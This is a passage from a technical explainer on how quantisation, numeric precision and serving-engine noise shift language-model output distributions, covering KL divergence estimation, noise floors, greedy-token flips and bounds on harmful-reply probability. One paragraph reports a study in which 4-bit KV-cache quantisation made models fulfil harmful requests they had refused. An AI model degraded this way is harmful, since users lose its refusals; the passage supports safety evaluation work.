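Sometimes the software returns only the log-probability of each token in the text, not the full logits. This is enough to estimate forward KL if the text comes from the original, because forward KL is the average of ln p(v) − ln q(v) over tokens drawn from p. A model's *likelihood loss* on a text is the average of its negative log-probabilities. The changed model's loss minus the original's, measured on replies sampled from the original, therefore estimates forward KL per token. Lu and Ni tried this in the serving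 engine vLLM on 4-bit and mixed 4- and 8-bit versions of Mistral-7B. The estimates were between 87% and 99% of the KL divergence they computed in 32-bit arithmetic.

The method fails on greedy replies. In the running example, the greedy reply is "refuse", and the loss rises by ln(0.9/0.768) = 0.159, nearly three times the KL divergence of 0.059. If the perturbation has the opposite sign, the changed model refuses with probability 0.961. The loss then changes by ln(0.9/0.961) = −0.065, although the KL divergence is 0.035. A negative value here means only that the changed model gives the original model's greedy reply a higher probability.

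Averaging the difference in log-probability over replies sampled from the original model gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the KL divergence. In the example, the difference is 0.159 when the original model samples "refuse" and −0.841 when it samples "comply". The standard deviation is 0.3, five times the mean, so reducing the standard error to 10% of the mean takes about 2,600 samples. For small changes, the same precision takes roughly 200 divided by the KL divergence, or 250,000 sampled tokens for a divergence of 0.0008.

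A better estimator averages exp(r) − 1 − r over the sampled tokens, where r = ln(q(v)/p(v)). It has the same mean, because q(v)/p(v) averages to 1 under p, and it is never negative. In the example it needs about 570 samples instead of 2,600. Wu and Xu show that when the only tokens available come from the changed model, the average of (p/q) ln(p/q) over them also equals forward KL in the contexts they came from.

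### Predicting KL divergence from the weights

Lu and Ni mainly asked whether one could predict the divergence before running the quantised model. The small-change formula has a counterpart for weights, in which a rounding error counts for more when its weight more strongly affects the log-probability of text sampled from the original model. The simplest version adds up these contributions weight by weight, which assumes that the effects of different errors don't systematically reinforce one another.

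For two models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2-7B, the prediction came within 15% of the measured divergence in 10 of 12 cases, with the extreme 5% removed on both sides. For a 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B, the measured divergence was 5.18 times the prediction. Nearly all the excess came from one weight matrix in the last layer. Quantising that matrix alone gave a KL divergence of 196 nats per 256-token reply, compared with 27 for quantising everything else. The errors in two of the matrix's 25,600 input columns happened to line up with directions that strongly affect the output. When Lu and Ni rounded the matrix's weights up or down at random, the alignment disappeared. This failure is a reason to measure the divergence of the actual file instead of relying on a prediction.

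### Numerical errors in the calculation

KL divergence is never negative, but software often returns negative values for it. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) investigates this problem in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Users have reported it since 2019, and the usual advice is to replace negative results with zero.

The KL divergence between similar distributions is a small difference between much larger numbers, so rounding errors can exceed it. Suppose a model has two possible outputs and the probability of "refuse" falls from 0.900 to 0.899. The two terms of the sum are +0.0010006 and −0.0009950, and the KL divergence is 0.0000055. The 16-bit format FP16 can only represent numbers near 0.9 in steps of about 0.0005, nearly ninety times the KL divergence.

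Yang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with six quantised versions on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. In FP16, PyTorch's standard KL function underestimated the mean divergence by 19.0% for an 8-bit version made with GPTQ (true mean 0.00045) and by 4.4% for one made by simple rounding (true mean 0.0018). It returned negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of tokens, respectively. For the 3-bit and 4-bit versions, with divergences between 0.1 and 1, the error in the mean was at most 0.1%. The function is therefore least reliable for the versions closest to the original. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gave the right mean for all six versions and returned negative values for only a handful of tokens.

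Replacing negative values with zero does not solve the problem, because many of the positive values are wrong too. In FP16, the result was off by at least 1% for 99% of tokens in the GPTQ version. Correcting the function is not enough either, because rounding has already made its inputs inaccurate. When Yang and colleagues gave an exact version of the function the same FP16 probabilities, it overestimated the GPTQ mean by 16.5%. PyTorch's "mean" averaging option makes the result too small, because it divides by the size of the vocabulary as well as by the number of positions. In FP16, this caused the result to round to zero for both 8-bit versions.

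The remedy is to start from the logits. With r_v = δ_v − ln E_p[exp δ], which equals ln(q(v)/p(v)), forward KL is

KL(p||q) = Σ_v p(v) (exp(r_v) − 1 − r_v).

No term is negative, so large terms no longer cancel. Yang and colleagues compute an equivalent sum in 64-bit arithmetic, with a special routine for values of r_v near zero. Their results matched their reference values on every token. The logits should stay in the format the model produced them in. Converting them from FP16 to BF16, which keeps fewer digits, changed the reported divergence of the 8-bit versions by 31% to 124%.

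### Wu and Xu's measurements

Wu and Xu applied this kind of comparison to nine ways of running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single GPU. They used the first 500 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and recorded every logit for the first reply token. The reference was Hugging Face's Transformers library in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32). The table compares seven other configurations with this reference.

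| Configuration | Largest logit change, mean | Total variation, mean | Total variation, 95th percentile | Total variation, maximum | KL, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.033 | 0.0012 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.000011 |
| FP16, vLLM, batches of 50 | 0.031 | 0.0013 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.000012 |
| BF16 | 0.257 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.092 | 0.00080 |
| BF16, vLLM, one at a time | 0.264 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.090 | 0.00077 |
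| BF16, vLLM, batches of 50 | 0.264 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.00063 |
| BF16 with 8-bit (FP8) weights | 0.974 | 0.036 | 0.120 | 0.242 | 0.0104 |
| BF16 with unfused attention | 2.067 | 0.071 | 0.261 | 0.931 | 0.067 |

The first five rows follow the theory closely. Rounding errors in BF16 are about eight times as large as in FP16, and both the logit changes and the total variation grow by about that factor. KL divergence scales with the square of a small perturbation, so it should grow about 64-fold, and the measured increase is 50- to 70-fold.

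The last row has the largest divergence, although its weights are the same as the original's. *Attention* combines information from different positions in the text. Fused attention keeps its intermediate results in 32-bit precision, while the unfused version rounds them to BF16 halfway through. The two versions agree almost exactly in FP32, where the largest logit change between them averages 0.00006 (the ninth configuration compared with the reference). In BF16, switching to unfused attention produced about six times as much KL divergence as rounding the weights to 8 bits. On one prompt the total variation was 0.93, so 93% of the probability had moved. Someone who quantised the weights and changed the attention code at the same time could easily attribute this divergence to quantisation.

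Wu and Xu found no violations of the range bounds in 7,000 comparisons across fourteen pairs of configurations. Since the bounds are theorems, this mainly confirms that the measurements were sound. The comparisons also show that the bounds are loose in practice. The mean total variation was about 7% of its bound, ε/2. For 8-bit weights, the mean KL divergence was 0.0104, while the average bound, ε²/2, was at least 0.47. Wu and Xu therefore recommend setting limits on total variation and KL divergence directly.

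Their figures cover only the first token of one model's replies to short questions, and they did not choose any of the questions to be harmful requests. They also simulated the 8-bit version by rounding the weights and then computing in BF16, so a system that does its arithmetic in 8 bits could differ more.

### The noise floor

The *noise floor* of a comparison is the difference between runs of the same weights. When Wu and Xu reran 25 prompts without changing anything, all nine configurations reproduced their logits exactly. In BF16, moving from Transformers to vLLM gave a mean KL divergence of 0.0011, and raising vLLM's batch size from 1 to 50 gave 0.0009. Both are about as large as the effect of switching from FP32 to BF16.

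Lu and Ni found that the choice of kernels mattered most. Using teacher forcing on Qwen3-8B, they measured differences of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per sequence whenever a change altered the order of additions, such as when the model was split over several GPUs. With the same kernels, repeat runs were identical, and processing 256 sequences at once instead of 8 made almost no difference.

Teacher forcing introduces a small discrepancy because it processes a whole text in one pass, while a model writing a reply processes one new token at a time. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found a mean KL divergence of about 10⁻¹⁰ in FP32, 0.000018 in FP16 and 0.0011 in BF16. In BF16, the most likely token differed at 1.9% of positions. The deterministic modes of serving engines do not always remove the discrepancy. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, *Vosti* (2026) found that one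 such mode, in the engine SGLang, gave identical logits for every batch size, but the logits from one-pass and token-by-token processing matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measured several sources of noise alongside quantisation. Its two models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, chose one answer from a fixed list. The table shows how many of 2,400 answers changed.

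| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| Serving engine | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

The 4-bit effects are well above all the noise, but the smallest 8-bit effects are about the same size as the largest restart effects. The kernel change is easy to overlook because the version of Transformers in this study selected the kernel based on the installed software packages, without reporting which one it selected.

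A single repeat run can badly underestimate the floor. Among the three pairs of runs from three starts of the 27B model in a 4-bit format, two pairs differed in 22 answers, with mean total variation of about 0.007, and the third differed in only 4, with a mean of about 0.001. The floor can also seem absent at some text lengths. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), changing the batch size had no effect on a small Qwen model with texts of 512 tokens, but with texts of 256 tokens it changed the gap between the leading logits at more than half of the steps. Even a batch size of one does not guarantee identical results. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B gave different greedy replies to the same prompt under the default attention software, and that the replies became identical after the researchers disabled it. Reusing stored computations from earlier requests can also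 change the results, an effect that quantisation amplifies according to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026). The test should therefore use the text lengths, batch sizes and cache settings of the real service, with several restarts of each version.

### Subtracting the noise

For small perturbations, KL divergence is half the variance of δ. If the noise is independent of the change in the weights, the two variances add, and so

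measured KL ≈ KL from the weights + KL from the noise.

Running the same weights twice gives an estimate of the second term, provided the two runs differ in engine, kernels and batch size in the same way as the original and changed runs. Subtracting the mean KL divergence between these two runs from the total leaves an estimate of the weights' effect. In Wu and Xu's data, going from BF16 to 8-bit weights gave a mean KL divergence of 0.0104. Taking the batch-size effect of 0.0009 as the noise leaves 0.0095.

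The subtraction works only for averages, because the noise at one position can add to the effect of the weights or cancel it. Total variation grows in proportion to δ rather than to its square, so subtracting the squares and taking the square root is a better approximation. For the same step, with a total variation of 0.036 and noise of 0.011, this gives about 0.035, while plain subtraction would give 0.025. Subtracting counts of changed answers is also unreliable. In *The Noise Floor*, 8-bit quantisation within vLLM changed 51 of the 9B model's answers, but quantisation combined with a change of engine changed only 47.

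It is uncertain how well the assumption of independence holds. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that rounding differences from separate sources are approximately additive. Wu and Xu's figures allow a rough check. In BF16, Transformers differs from the FP32 reference by 0.00080 and vLLM by 0.00077. If their errors were independent, the divergence between the two would be about 0.0016, but the measured value is 0.0011. The two apparently share some of their error, so simple addition overstates the noise in such a comparison. *The Noise Floor* computes an interval for each effect by resampling the same prompts for every pair of runs. The same method can give an interval for the corrected divergence, and if that interval includes zero, the comparison has not detected an effect of the weights.

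A cleaner way to isolate the effect of the weights is to run both versions in FP32, where the noise is negligible. This matters most for good 8-bit versions. The GPTQ version that Yang and colleagues tested had a KL divergence of 0.00045, 25 times the FP16 noise for that model but less than half the BF16 noise. Users of a BF16 service still receive replies that contain the noise, so a limit on the deployed system's behaviour should apply to the measured divergence without subtracting the noise.

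## How divergence turns into changed tokens

Under greedy decoding, a small change in probabilities affects a reply only if it changes which token is most likely. A *flip* is a context in which the original and changed models have different most likely tokens. The running example has no flip, because "refuse" remains more likely than "comply". Whether a perturbation can cause a flip depends on the *margin*, the gap between the two highest logits in the original model.

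### The margin condition

A flip is impossible when the range S of the logit perturbation δ is smaller than the margin m. Let v be the original model's most likely token and u any other token. In the original model, the logit of v exceeds that of u by at least m. The perturbation changes this difference by δ_v − δ_u, which is at least −S because no two entries of δ differ by more than S. The difference in the changed model is therefore at least m − S, which is positive when S < m, so v remains the most likely token. Since S is at most 2ε, a flip is also impossible whenever ε < m/2.

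In the running example, the margin is 2.2 and S is 1, so the greedy token cannot change. A perturbation that pushes the two logits equally in opposite directions would need an ε of more than 1.1 to change it.

The condition guarantees that the top token stays the same, but the token may also stay the same when the condition fails. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) show in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that the top token v changes exactly when, for some other token u, δ_u − δ_v exceeds v's original lead over u. Errors on tokens far behind v, which usually determine S, therefore have no effect on the choice.

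Wu and Xu compared configurations against 32-bit arithmetic and counted the flips by margin. The median margin over their 500 prompts was 2.31, and a tenth of the prompts had margins below about 0.35.

| Configuration | Flips, margin below 0.5 (62 prompts) | Flips, margin 0.5 to 1 (62 prompts) | Flips, margin 1 or more (376 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| FP16, vLLM, batches of 50 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
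| BF16, vLLM, one at a time | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| BF16, vLLM, batches of 50 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| BF16 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| BF16 with 8-bit weights | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| BF16 with unfused attention | 22 | 5 | 10 |

In the first five rows, every flip occurred on the 39 prompts with a margin below 0.25. Plain BF16 changed the top token on 1.8% of all prompts but on 23% of those 39. The largest logit change in BF16 averaged 0.257, so for a typical prompt the margin condition rules out flips only above a margin of about 0.5, well above the margins where these flips occurred.

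Margins this small are fairly common in ordinary text. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports a margin of at most 0.25 at 5.6% of positions in greedy answers to school mathematics problems and at 10% to 11% of positions in greedy answers to science exam questions. Some of these positions are exact ties, because BF16 can represent numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, in BF16 and FP16 on 100 mathematics problems, and 59 of the replies differed. In 30 of those 59, the margin at the first differing token was exactly zero. In matched replies that stayed identical, the median margin was 5.9.

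### Why flips grow as the square root of KL divergence

Suppose that only two tokens compete in each context and that the margins between their logits are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The changed model widens or narrows each margin by 0.2, with equal probability. The margin is below 0.2 in 2% of contexts and narrows in half of these, so the top token flips in 1% of contexts. The average KL divergence is about 0.001. If the margins instead change by 0.4, the flip rate doubles to 2%, but the KL divergence quadruples to 0.004 because it depends on the square of the change. The flip rate is therefore proportional to √KL.

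The general formula is

flip rate ≈ ½ × (density of margins near zero) × (average size of the change in the gap).

The density is the share of contexts per unit of margin, which is 0.1 in the example. The factor of ½ appears because only changes that narrow the gap can cause a flip.

Reducing KL divergence therefore reduces the flip rate by a smaller proportion. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined three Gemma models that Google had trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. Their KL divergence was 29% to 57% of what the same rounding caused in the ordinary versions, but their flip rate was 55% to 77% as high. The square roots of the KL divergence ratios predict the flip rate ratios to within a few per cent.

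### Flips per unit of total variation

Felicio's main study covers 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Nine methods produced the copies: three quantise the weights, one quantises the results a model stores from earlier tokens (the *KV cache*), three set some weights to zero, one removes whole layers, and one adds Gaussian noise to the weights. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text by teacher forcing. The texts were mostly the originals' greedy answers to mathematics and exam questions, along with continuations of Wikipedia articles. Because BF16 ties can distort the results for very small perturbations, Felicio recomputed the final layer in 32-bit arithmetic for every analysis of margins.

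The flip rate divided by the mean total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies, so a total variation of 0.03 corresponds to about three flips per 100 tokens. The flip rate divided by √KL varied much more, from 0.13 to 0.57 across combinations of model and text. A KL divergence of 0.01 can therefore correspond to anywhere from 1.3 to 5.7 flips per 100 tokens. But for a single model on a single text, one curve relating flips to KL divergence fitted all nine methods to within 5.5%.

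The two-token example shows why the ratio of the flip rate to total variation can be close to 1. When a small perturbation changes the gap by Δ, total variation is about p(1 − p)|Δ|, where p is the probability of the leading token. As the margin grows from zero, p rises from ½ to 1 with slope p(1 − p), so the integral of p(1 − p) over all margins is ½. The mean total variation is then ½ × density × average |Δ|, which is also the formula for the flip rate.

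Real text differs from this example in two ways whose effects largely cancel. Larger margins are less common than small ones, which raises the number of flips per unit of total variation. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers that number. Felicio simulated adding independent Gaussian noise to the original models' logits, and the resulting ratios matched the measured ones with a median error of about 3%. The ratio therefore seems to be near 1 because of the original models' distributions and because the perturbations move the top logits much as random noise does.

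No theorem guarantees such a ratio, but Felicio does prove that a flip requires total variation of at least half the difference in probability between the original's top two tokens. For another token to overtake the top one, the top token's loss and the other's gain must together cover at least that difference, and neither can exceed the total variation. Compression causes far fewer flips than this result allows, and the copies reached a median of only 16% of the limit.

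The ratio is also an average over contexts with many different margins, so it may not hold for a narrow set of them. If all thousand harmful requests had the distribution in the running example, total variation would be 0.13, but there would be no flips.

### How averaging distorts KL divergence

KL divergence turns into flips at such different rates mainly because people average it over tokens before taking the square root. For example, two texts of 100 tokens can both have a mean KL divergence of 0.01, the first with 0.01 at every position and the second with 0.25 at four positions and zero at the other 96. In Felicio's data, total variation averages about 0.47 times √KL at individual positions, which gives the following values.

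| | Even text | Concentrated text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean KL | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean of √KL at each position | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Mean total variation | 0.047 | 0.009 |
| Expected flips per 100 tokens | about 5 | about 1 |

Solutions to mathematics problems resemble the concentrated text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. In Wikipedia text, uncertainty is spread more evenly across tokens. Felicio measured this effect as the ratio of the mean of √KL to the square root of the mean KL, which is 1 for the even text and 0.2 for the concentrated text. The median ratio was 0.38 on mathematics and 0.75 on natural text, and the ratio accounted for 70% of the variation in the conversion factor (on a logarithmic scale).

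This makes it risky to compare KL figures from different reports. Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with more flips had the smaller divergence.

| Pairs compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

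Someone who has both models can avoid the conversion altogether, because the teacher-forced run that yields the divergence also yields the number of flips.

### Predictions that failed

Felicio registered five predictions for a new kind of text, Python code, before generating it, first for three models and then for five more. All eight models had been in the main study.

| Prediction for code | Models in which it held |
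|---|---|
| Flips grow as a power of KL between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
| Flips per unit of total variation lie between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Total variation per unit of √KL, taken token by token, lies between 0.44 and 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
| The concentration of KL over tokens predicts its conversion factor to within 15% | 3 of 8 |
| Every compression method lies within 5.5% of one KL curve | 0 of 8 |

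The allowed range for total variation was wide, but the actual values ranged only from 0.98 to 1.05. The last test was strict, since only 38% of the combinations in the main study would have passed it. Even so, some methods deviated from the common KL curve by as much as 43% on code.

A second registered test used three new models and included quantised versions running on real low-precision software. Total variation failed some of the criteria in this test too. The median ratio for Mistral-Nemo on code was 0.91, below the registered minimum of 0.99, and Granite narrowly missed the same minimum at 0.987. Felicio had required 90% of versions to fall between 0.89 and 1.29, but only 58% of the Mistral-Nemo versions did so on code and 75% on natural text. When Felicio used one text to predict flips on another, total variation was off by 10% to 16% and KL divergence by 34% to 53%. The prediction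 for Mistral-Nemo missed its 10% target. The 8-bit floating-point format FP8 remains untested because 10 of its 12 runs produced infinite or undefined logits.

Wu and Xu's figures provide a rough outside check. Dividing their flip rates by mean total variation gives ratios of 1.04 for unfused attention, 1.23 for 8-bit weights and 1.2 to 1.8 for the BF16 configurations. The FP16 ratio is about 5, but it is based on only three flips. *Sirius-Tiamat* found a clearer exception in its small decision model. The median ratio was 0.92 for weight rounding on familiar kinds of questions, but 1.75 over all compression methods on public benchmark questions unlike the model's training data. The model was close to guessing on those benchmark questions, so many of its options were probably nearly tied.

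Fine-tuning is a larger gap in the evidence, because Felicio did not test it in general. Felicio warns against assuming that the ratio carries over, since fine-tuning may not move logits the way random noise does. Flip rates also do not measure how the flips affect accuracy. Two compressed versions of one Gemma model had nearly equal flip rates, but one lost 33 points of accuracy in mathematics and the other gained 5.

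### Treating the perturbation as noise

The flip formula gives a rate over many contexts. To estimate the chance of a flip in one particular context, *The Vulnerability Window* models the change in the margin as Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A decision with margin m then flips with probability

Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This gives 50% for a tie, 16% for a margin of one σ and 2.3% for a margin of two σ. In the earlier example of independent noise, σ for the gap is 0.14, so a context with a margin of 0.1 flips with probability 24%, while "refuse" in the running example, with its margin of 2.2, is more than 15σ from flipping.

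The researchers tested this on *reward models*, which score replies so that better ones can be favoured in training or selection. A decision is a choice between two replies, and the margin is the difference in their scores. The researchers quantised eight reward models to 4 bits, using up to four methods per model, and compared decisions on 2,985 pairs of replies. Between 1.1% and 12.3% of the decisions flipped. They calculated σ directly from the changes in margins, without fitting it to the flips.

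The flips mostly occurred where predicted, with at least 89% having a margin below 2σ in each of the 30 combinations of model and method. Under the same 4-bit method, the share of all decisions with margins that small fell from 25% for the smallest model in one family (0.6 billion parameters) to 7% for the largest (8 billion), which explains why the small models were less stable.

It was less accurate about the number of flips, which it overestimated in all 30 combinations, typically by 20% to 45%. The researchers don't know why. Rounding shrank the margins of some models, but allowing for this shrinkage and a constant shift improved predictions on held-out data in only 17 of the 30.

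For *generative judges*, the noise model sometimes erred in the other direction, underestimating flips in two of six cases. These judges are ordinary language models that choose the better reply by producing the token "A" or "B", so they are closer than reward models to the decisions studied in this section. For Qwen2.5-3B with simple 4-bit rounding, the noise model predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Decisions flipped at margins of three to five σ, where the Gaussian formula gives a probability of about 0.1% or less. The formula would therefore have been a badly misleading safety limit for this judge.

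When the sample resembled the data of interest, measuring the flip rate on it gave better predictions than the noise model. The rate measured on 200 problems from the reward benchmark predicted the rate on the remaining problems with an average error of 1.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the noise model. The noise model did better when the data changed. When both methods were carried over from the benchmark to deliberately misleading mathematics solutions, the noise model's error was 0.6 points and the measured rate's was 3.4, because a fixed rate cannot adjust to different margins. A logistic curve fitted to the margins did about as well as the noise model, so the benefit comes from using margins rather than from the Gaussian shape.

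### Where the divergence lies in reasoning text

*Reasoning models* write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) gave a model and its 3-bit quantised version the same text from solutions to mathematics problems and computed the KL divergence at each position. They then averaged the divergence separately for each token the quantised model had sampled. The tokens with the highest averages included "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "maybe", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Mathematical symbols and formatting had the lowest averages.

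KL divergence closely followed the original model's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over tokens (rank correlation 0.92). This fits the earlier estimate for independent noise, which rises with the model's uncertainty. High divergence at "Wait" therefore does not necessarily mean that quantisation damaged the logits more there. *Precision on Demand* (2026) found that flips in a small model also concentrate at uncertain steps. It points out that entropy can miss some of them, because when two tokens split most of the probability almost evenly, the margin between them is small but entropy may be only moderate.

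Lotfi and colleagues sampled replies at a temperature of 0.6, so their results concern shifts in probability rather than greedy flips. Quantising a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 3 bits lengthened its average solution from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens and cut its accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0%. In 139 of its 265 wrong answers, the quantised model had reached the correct result but did not settle on it, compared with 19 of 72 for the unquantised model. Lowering the logits of 50 hesitation words reduced the 139 cases to 58, while penalising random tokens did not produce a similar improvement. This is good evidence that a few uncertain positions can decide how a long reply turns out.

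### How one flip redirects a greedy reply

After the first flip in a greedy reply, the two models read different texts, so the limit on δ, which applies only to identical contexts, no longer bounds the difference between their logits. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* uses teacher forcing so that one flip does not count again in every later difference. In replies from Qwen3-8B to 15 prompts, a version with 5.7 bits per weight had 124 flips in 6,531 tokens, or 1.9%. At that rate, if flips were independent, a 100-token greedy reply would have an 85% chance of at least one. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because Felicio found that disagreements cluster.

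Rounding noise alone can change many replies. *Vega-Fafnir* studied speculative decoding, in which a fast method proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. Checking four tokens at once instead of computing them one by one changes only the rounding. Of 150 greedy replies, 32% had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128. Across six models, Du and colleagues found that 49% to 100% of greedy replies differed between BF16 and FP16.

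A different wording often leads to the same result. Only 26% of the programs that Du and colleagues generated with Qwen2.5-3B were identical in the two formats, but 98% had the same test results. The model was less stable on mathematics problems, where 19% of its answers changed between right and wrong.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) quantised the KV cache to 4 bits and examined harmful requests that the model had refused before the change but fulfilled after it. In all 465 such replies from Qwen-2.5-7B, the first token was different. In the 50 from Mistral-7B, the first difference came at a median of token 6 and never later than token 31. These positions don't show that the first different token was enough by itself to turn a refusal into compliance.

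## What a divergence bound says about the chance of a harmful reply

Safety tests evaluate whole replies, so a limit on the next-token distribution helps only if it extends to whole replies. It can be extended by comparing both models on texts that one of them wrote. This gives the models the same text to continue at each step, whereas their own replies would differ after the first differing token.

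### From one token to a whole reply

A model's probability for a whole reply is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the text before it. The log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for a reply is therefore a sum with one term per token. Averaging that sum over the original model's replies gives the *chain rule*:

KL(P||Q) = Σ_t E_P[KL divergence at token t].

P and Q are the two models' distributions over whole replies, and E_P is the average over contexts in the original model's replies. *VeriCache* (2026) gives the proof for a language model and a copy whose KV cache has lost some information.

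Suppose the running example has a second decision. After "comply", the next token determines whether the model gives full or partial help, and the original model then chooses full help with probability 0.1. The same perturbation raises that probability to 0.232. After "refuse", the two models are identical. Only a tenth of the original model's replies reach the second decision, so the forward KL for the whole reply is 0.059 + 0.1 × 0.059 = 0.065. The perturbed model reaches it with probability 0.232, so the reverse KL is 0.073 + 0.232 × 0.073 = 0.090. The overall probability of full help rises from 1% to 5.4%, which is more than five times as high.

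If the range of the logit perturbation is at most S in every context, each term of the sum is at most S²/8. For a reply of n tokens,

KL(P||Q) ≤ nS²/8 ≤ nε²/2.

When replies vary in length, n can be the mean length of the original model's replies. The same limit holds for reverse KL if n is the mean length of the changed model's replies, which can be much larger. For example, the 3-bit reasoning model that Lotfi and colleagues studied wrote more than four times as many tokens as the original model.

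The limit on the logits has to hold in every context that a reply can reach, and an average over contexts does not establish this. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no function of the reply-level KL divergence can limit the largest KL divergence at a single token. In their proof, the two models differ by 1 nat in one context, which the original model reaches with probability p, and agree everywhere else. The reply-level divergence is then p, which can be arbitrarily small. They add that such a context can arise in practice in a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks it uses. Two programs running the same model may then give the same token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001.

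Sampling can partly fill this gap. If the range stays below the limit S throughout 3,000 replies sampled from the changed model, then with 95% confidence, at most about 0.1% of the model's replies reach a context where the limit fails. Adding this 0.1% to any bound on the change in an event's probability accounts for those replies. To see why, imagine a hybrid that follows the changed model but switches to the original wherever the limit fails. The limit holds for the hybrid in every context, and the hybrid differs from the changed model only in replies that reach a context where the limit fails for the changed model.

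*Sparse but Critical* (2026) analyses hybrids of this kind for a base model and a version trained further by reinforcement learning. If the hybrid switches to the second model whenever the KL divergence at a token exceeds a threshold, its reply-level divergence from the second model is at most the threshold times the maximum length. A service could enforce a limit this way, but it would have to run both models on every token.

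### The change in the probability of any event

Pinsker's inequality applies to whole replies just as it does to single tokens. Let A be any set of replies, such as all those that a particular judge would call harmful. Then

|Q(A) − P(A)| ≤ √(KL(P||Q)/2) ≤ ε√n/2.

With ε = 0.01 and n = 500, the total KL divergence is at most 0.025, and the chance of a harmful reply can change by at most 11 percentage points. If the original model gives harmful replies to 2% of requests, its replacement could give them to at most 13%. With ε = 0.26, roughly the average of the largest logit change that Wu and Xu measured for BF16, and n = 300, the total is at most 10.1. The limit on the change is then 2.25, which gives no information because it is above 1. The limit reaches 1 at n = 4/ε², which is 40,000 tokens for ε = 0.01 and 59 for ε = 0.26. These figures assume sampling at temperature 1 without truncation.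 At temperature T, ε/T replaces ε.

Adding up each token's total variation also gives a valid limit, but that limit grows in proportion to n instead of √n. For a reply of 4,096 tokens, Li and colleagues consider a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 and a total variation of at most 0.005 at each token. The total variations add up to about 20, while Pinsker's inequality applied to the total KL divergence gives 0.45. Adding gives a tighter limit only over short stretches, when the total variation at each token is small relative to √KL.

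No general bound can be much tighter than the √n bound. Suppose each of 500 tokens is a fair coin toss, and a perturbation with ε = 0.01 raises the chance of heads on each toss from 0.5 to 0.505. The expected number of heads rises by 2.5, and its standard deviation is 11.2. The chance of getting more than 250 heads therefore rises by about 9 percentage points, close to the limit of 11. The chance of a harmful reply could rise in the same way if harm depended on many small choices that all shifted in the same direction. If one early token determines whether the model refuses or complies, the later tokens increase the bound without affecting the outcome.

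Limits calculated from measured KL divergence are much stronger than those calculated from ε. The table uses Wu and Xu's averages for the first reply token and assumes that every token in a 300-token reply diverges by the same amount, an assumption they did not test.

| Configuration | KL per token | KL per reply | Largest possible change in any event |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.000011 | 0.0034 | 4 points |
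| BF16 | 0.00080 | 0.24 | 35 points |
| BF16 with 8-bit weights | 0.0104 | 3.1 | 98 points |

The last entry uses the *Bretagnolle–Huber inequality*, which limits the change to

√(1 − exp(−KL)).

The Bretagnolle–Huber limit is always below 1. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality gives the smaller limit up to a KL divergence of 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber gives the smaller one above that. In the example with ε = 0.26, Bretagnolle–Huber limits the change in the chance of a harmful reply to 99.998 percentage points, which in practice rules out almost nothing.

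The limits become this weak because they cover every event, including ones unrelated to safety. *VeriCache* proves that if the expected KL divergence stays above some fixed amount at every position, the total grows at least in proportion to length. Someone who knows both models' probabilities can then usually tell which model wrote a long reply. The event that a reply looks like the changed model's work therefore has very different probabilities under the two models, and the limits must allow for that difference even if the harm rate has hardly changed.

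Bounds on properties that depend on more than one reply become uninformative sooner. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives √KL as the limit on how much the average similarity of two replies to the same prompt, scored from 0 to 1, can change. This limit gives no information once the reply-level divergence reaches 1 nat. At 0.01 nats per token, a reply reaches 1 nat after 100 tokens.

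### Rare harmful replies

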